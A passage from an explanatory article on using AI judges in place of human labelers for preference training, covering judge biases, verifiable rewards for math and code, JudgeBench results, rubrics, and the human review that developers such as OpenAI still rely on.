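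Averaging four independent scores for each answer would halve that false gap. A developer can also have a second judge compare the two selected answers, much as Arena collects new votes after a release. Neither remedy helps if the judge has a consistent bias. If it prefers long answers, the longest of the eight will tend to be the chosen one, and the bias will be stronger than in a random pair.

### Do judges just repeat what their makers taught them?

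Most chat models have already been trained on human comparisons. If a developer uses one as a judge, its labels reflect the choices, and any blind spots, of people whom another company hired and instructed. Everyone who uses the same judge gets the same blind spots. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another.

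Defenders of AI judges can point out that human labelers are biased too, and that a judge is easier to correct. A developer can reword the judge's instructions and relabel a million pairs, but can't easily retrain human labelers and ask them to start over. A judge's bias can also differ from what people expect. In the grammar study, people preferred corrections that rewrote the sentence 83.3% of the time and AI judges only 66.7%, although the researchers had worried that the judges would favor rewrites.

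The Google study provides stronger evidence against the objection. Its PaLM 2 judge was trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, and its labels still worked as well as human ones for summaries and helpful dialogue. When the judge was the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, so the gains don't depend on copying a larger model.

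Still, the judge had learned from text and examples that people wrote. It can apply what it learned about good summaries to a new pair, but it can't detect that users have grown tired of a style, or that a group missing from its training data wants something else. Somebody has to ask people to find that out. This is consistent with the test by Xu and colleagues, in which a reward model barely improved without new human labels.

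### When a program can check the answer

Some tasks don't need a judge of either kind. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program compares the policy's result with the solution. For code, it runs tests. The program returns a reward for each new answer, so nobody has to decide which of two answers is better. The check works as well on later versions of the policy as on the first.

These are also tasks on which AI judges can be very good. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each hard pair is correct, *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives these results for models from 2024 and early 2025:

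| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, at high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, judged every coding pair correctly but got about a third of the knowledge pairs wrong. Reasoning lets a judge work through a program but doesn't give it facts it never learned.

A correct answer can still be confusing, and code that passes its tests can be hard for the next programmer to read. To judge qualities like clarity and readability, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge checks one at a time. The criteria for a letter to a landlord might be that it states the problem, gives a deadline and stays polite. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend this kind of training to subjects without checkable answers. With rubrics,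 people write criteria instead of choosing between outputs, and unlike comparisons, the criteria don't go out of date when the model changes.

### What people still do

Developers still report using human judgments to check the models. Skywork used human labels to test its reward models and as examples for its AI judges. GLM-4.5 and Command A also relied partly on human preferences.

According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, people write some of the ideal answers it uses for supervised fine-tuning, and experienced staff talk with each new model before release. After the update failed, OpenAI said it would give these staff members' impressions more weight and let them block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly.

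Demand for human work hasn't fallen overall. The Next Web reports that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion by April, and that Mercor's passed $1 billion. This revenue covers much more than comparisons, and the figures don't show how much of it still comes from them.
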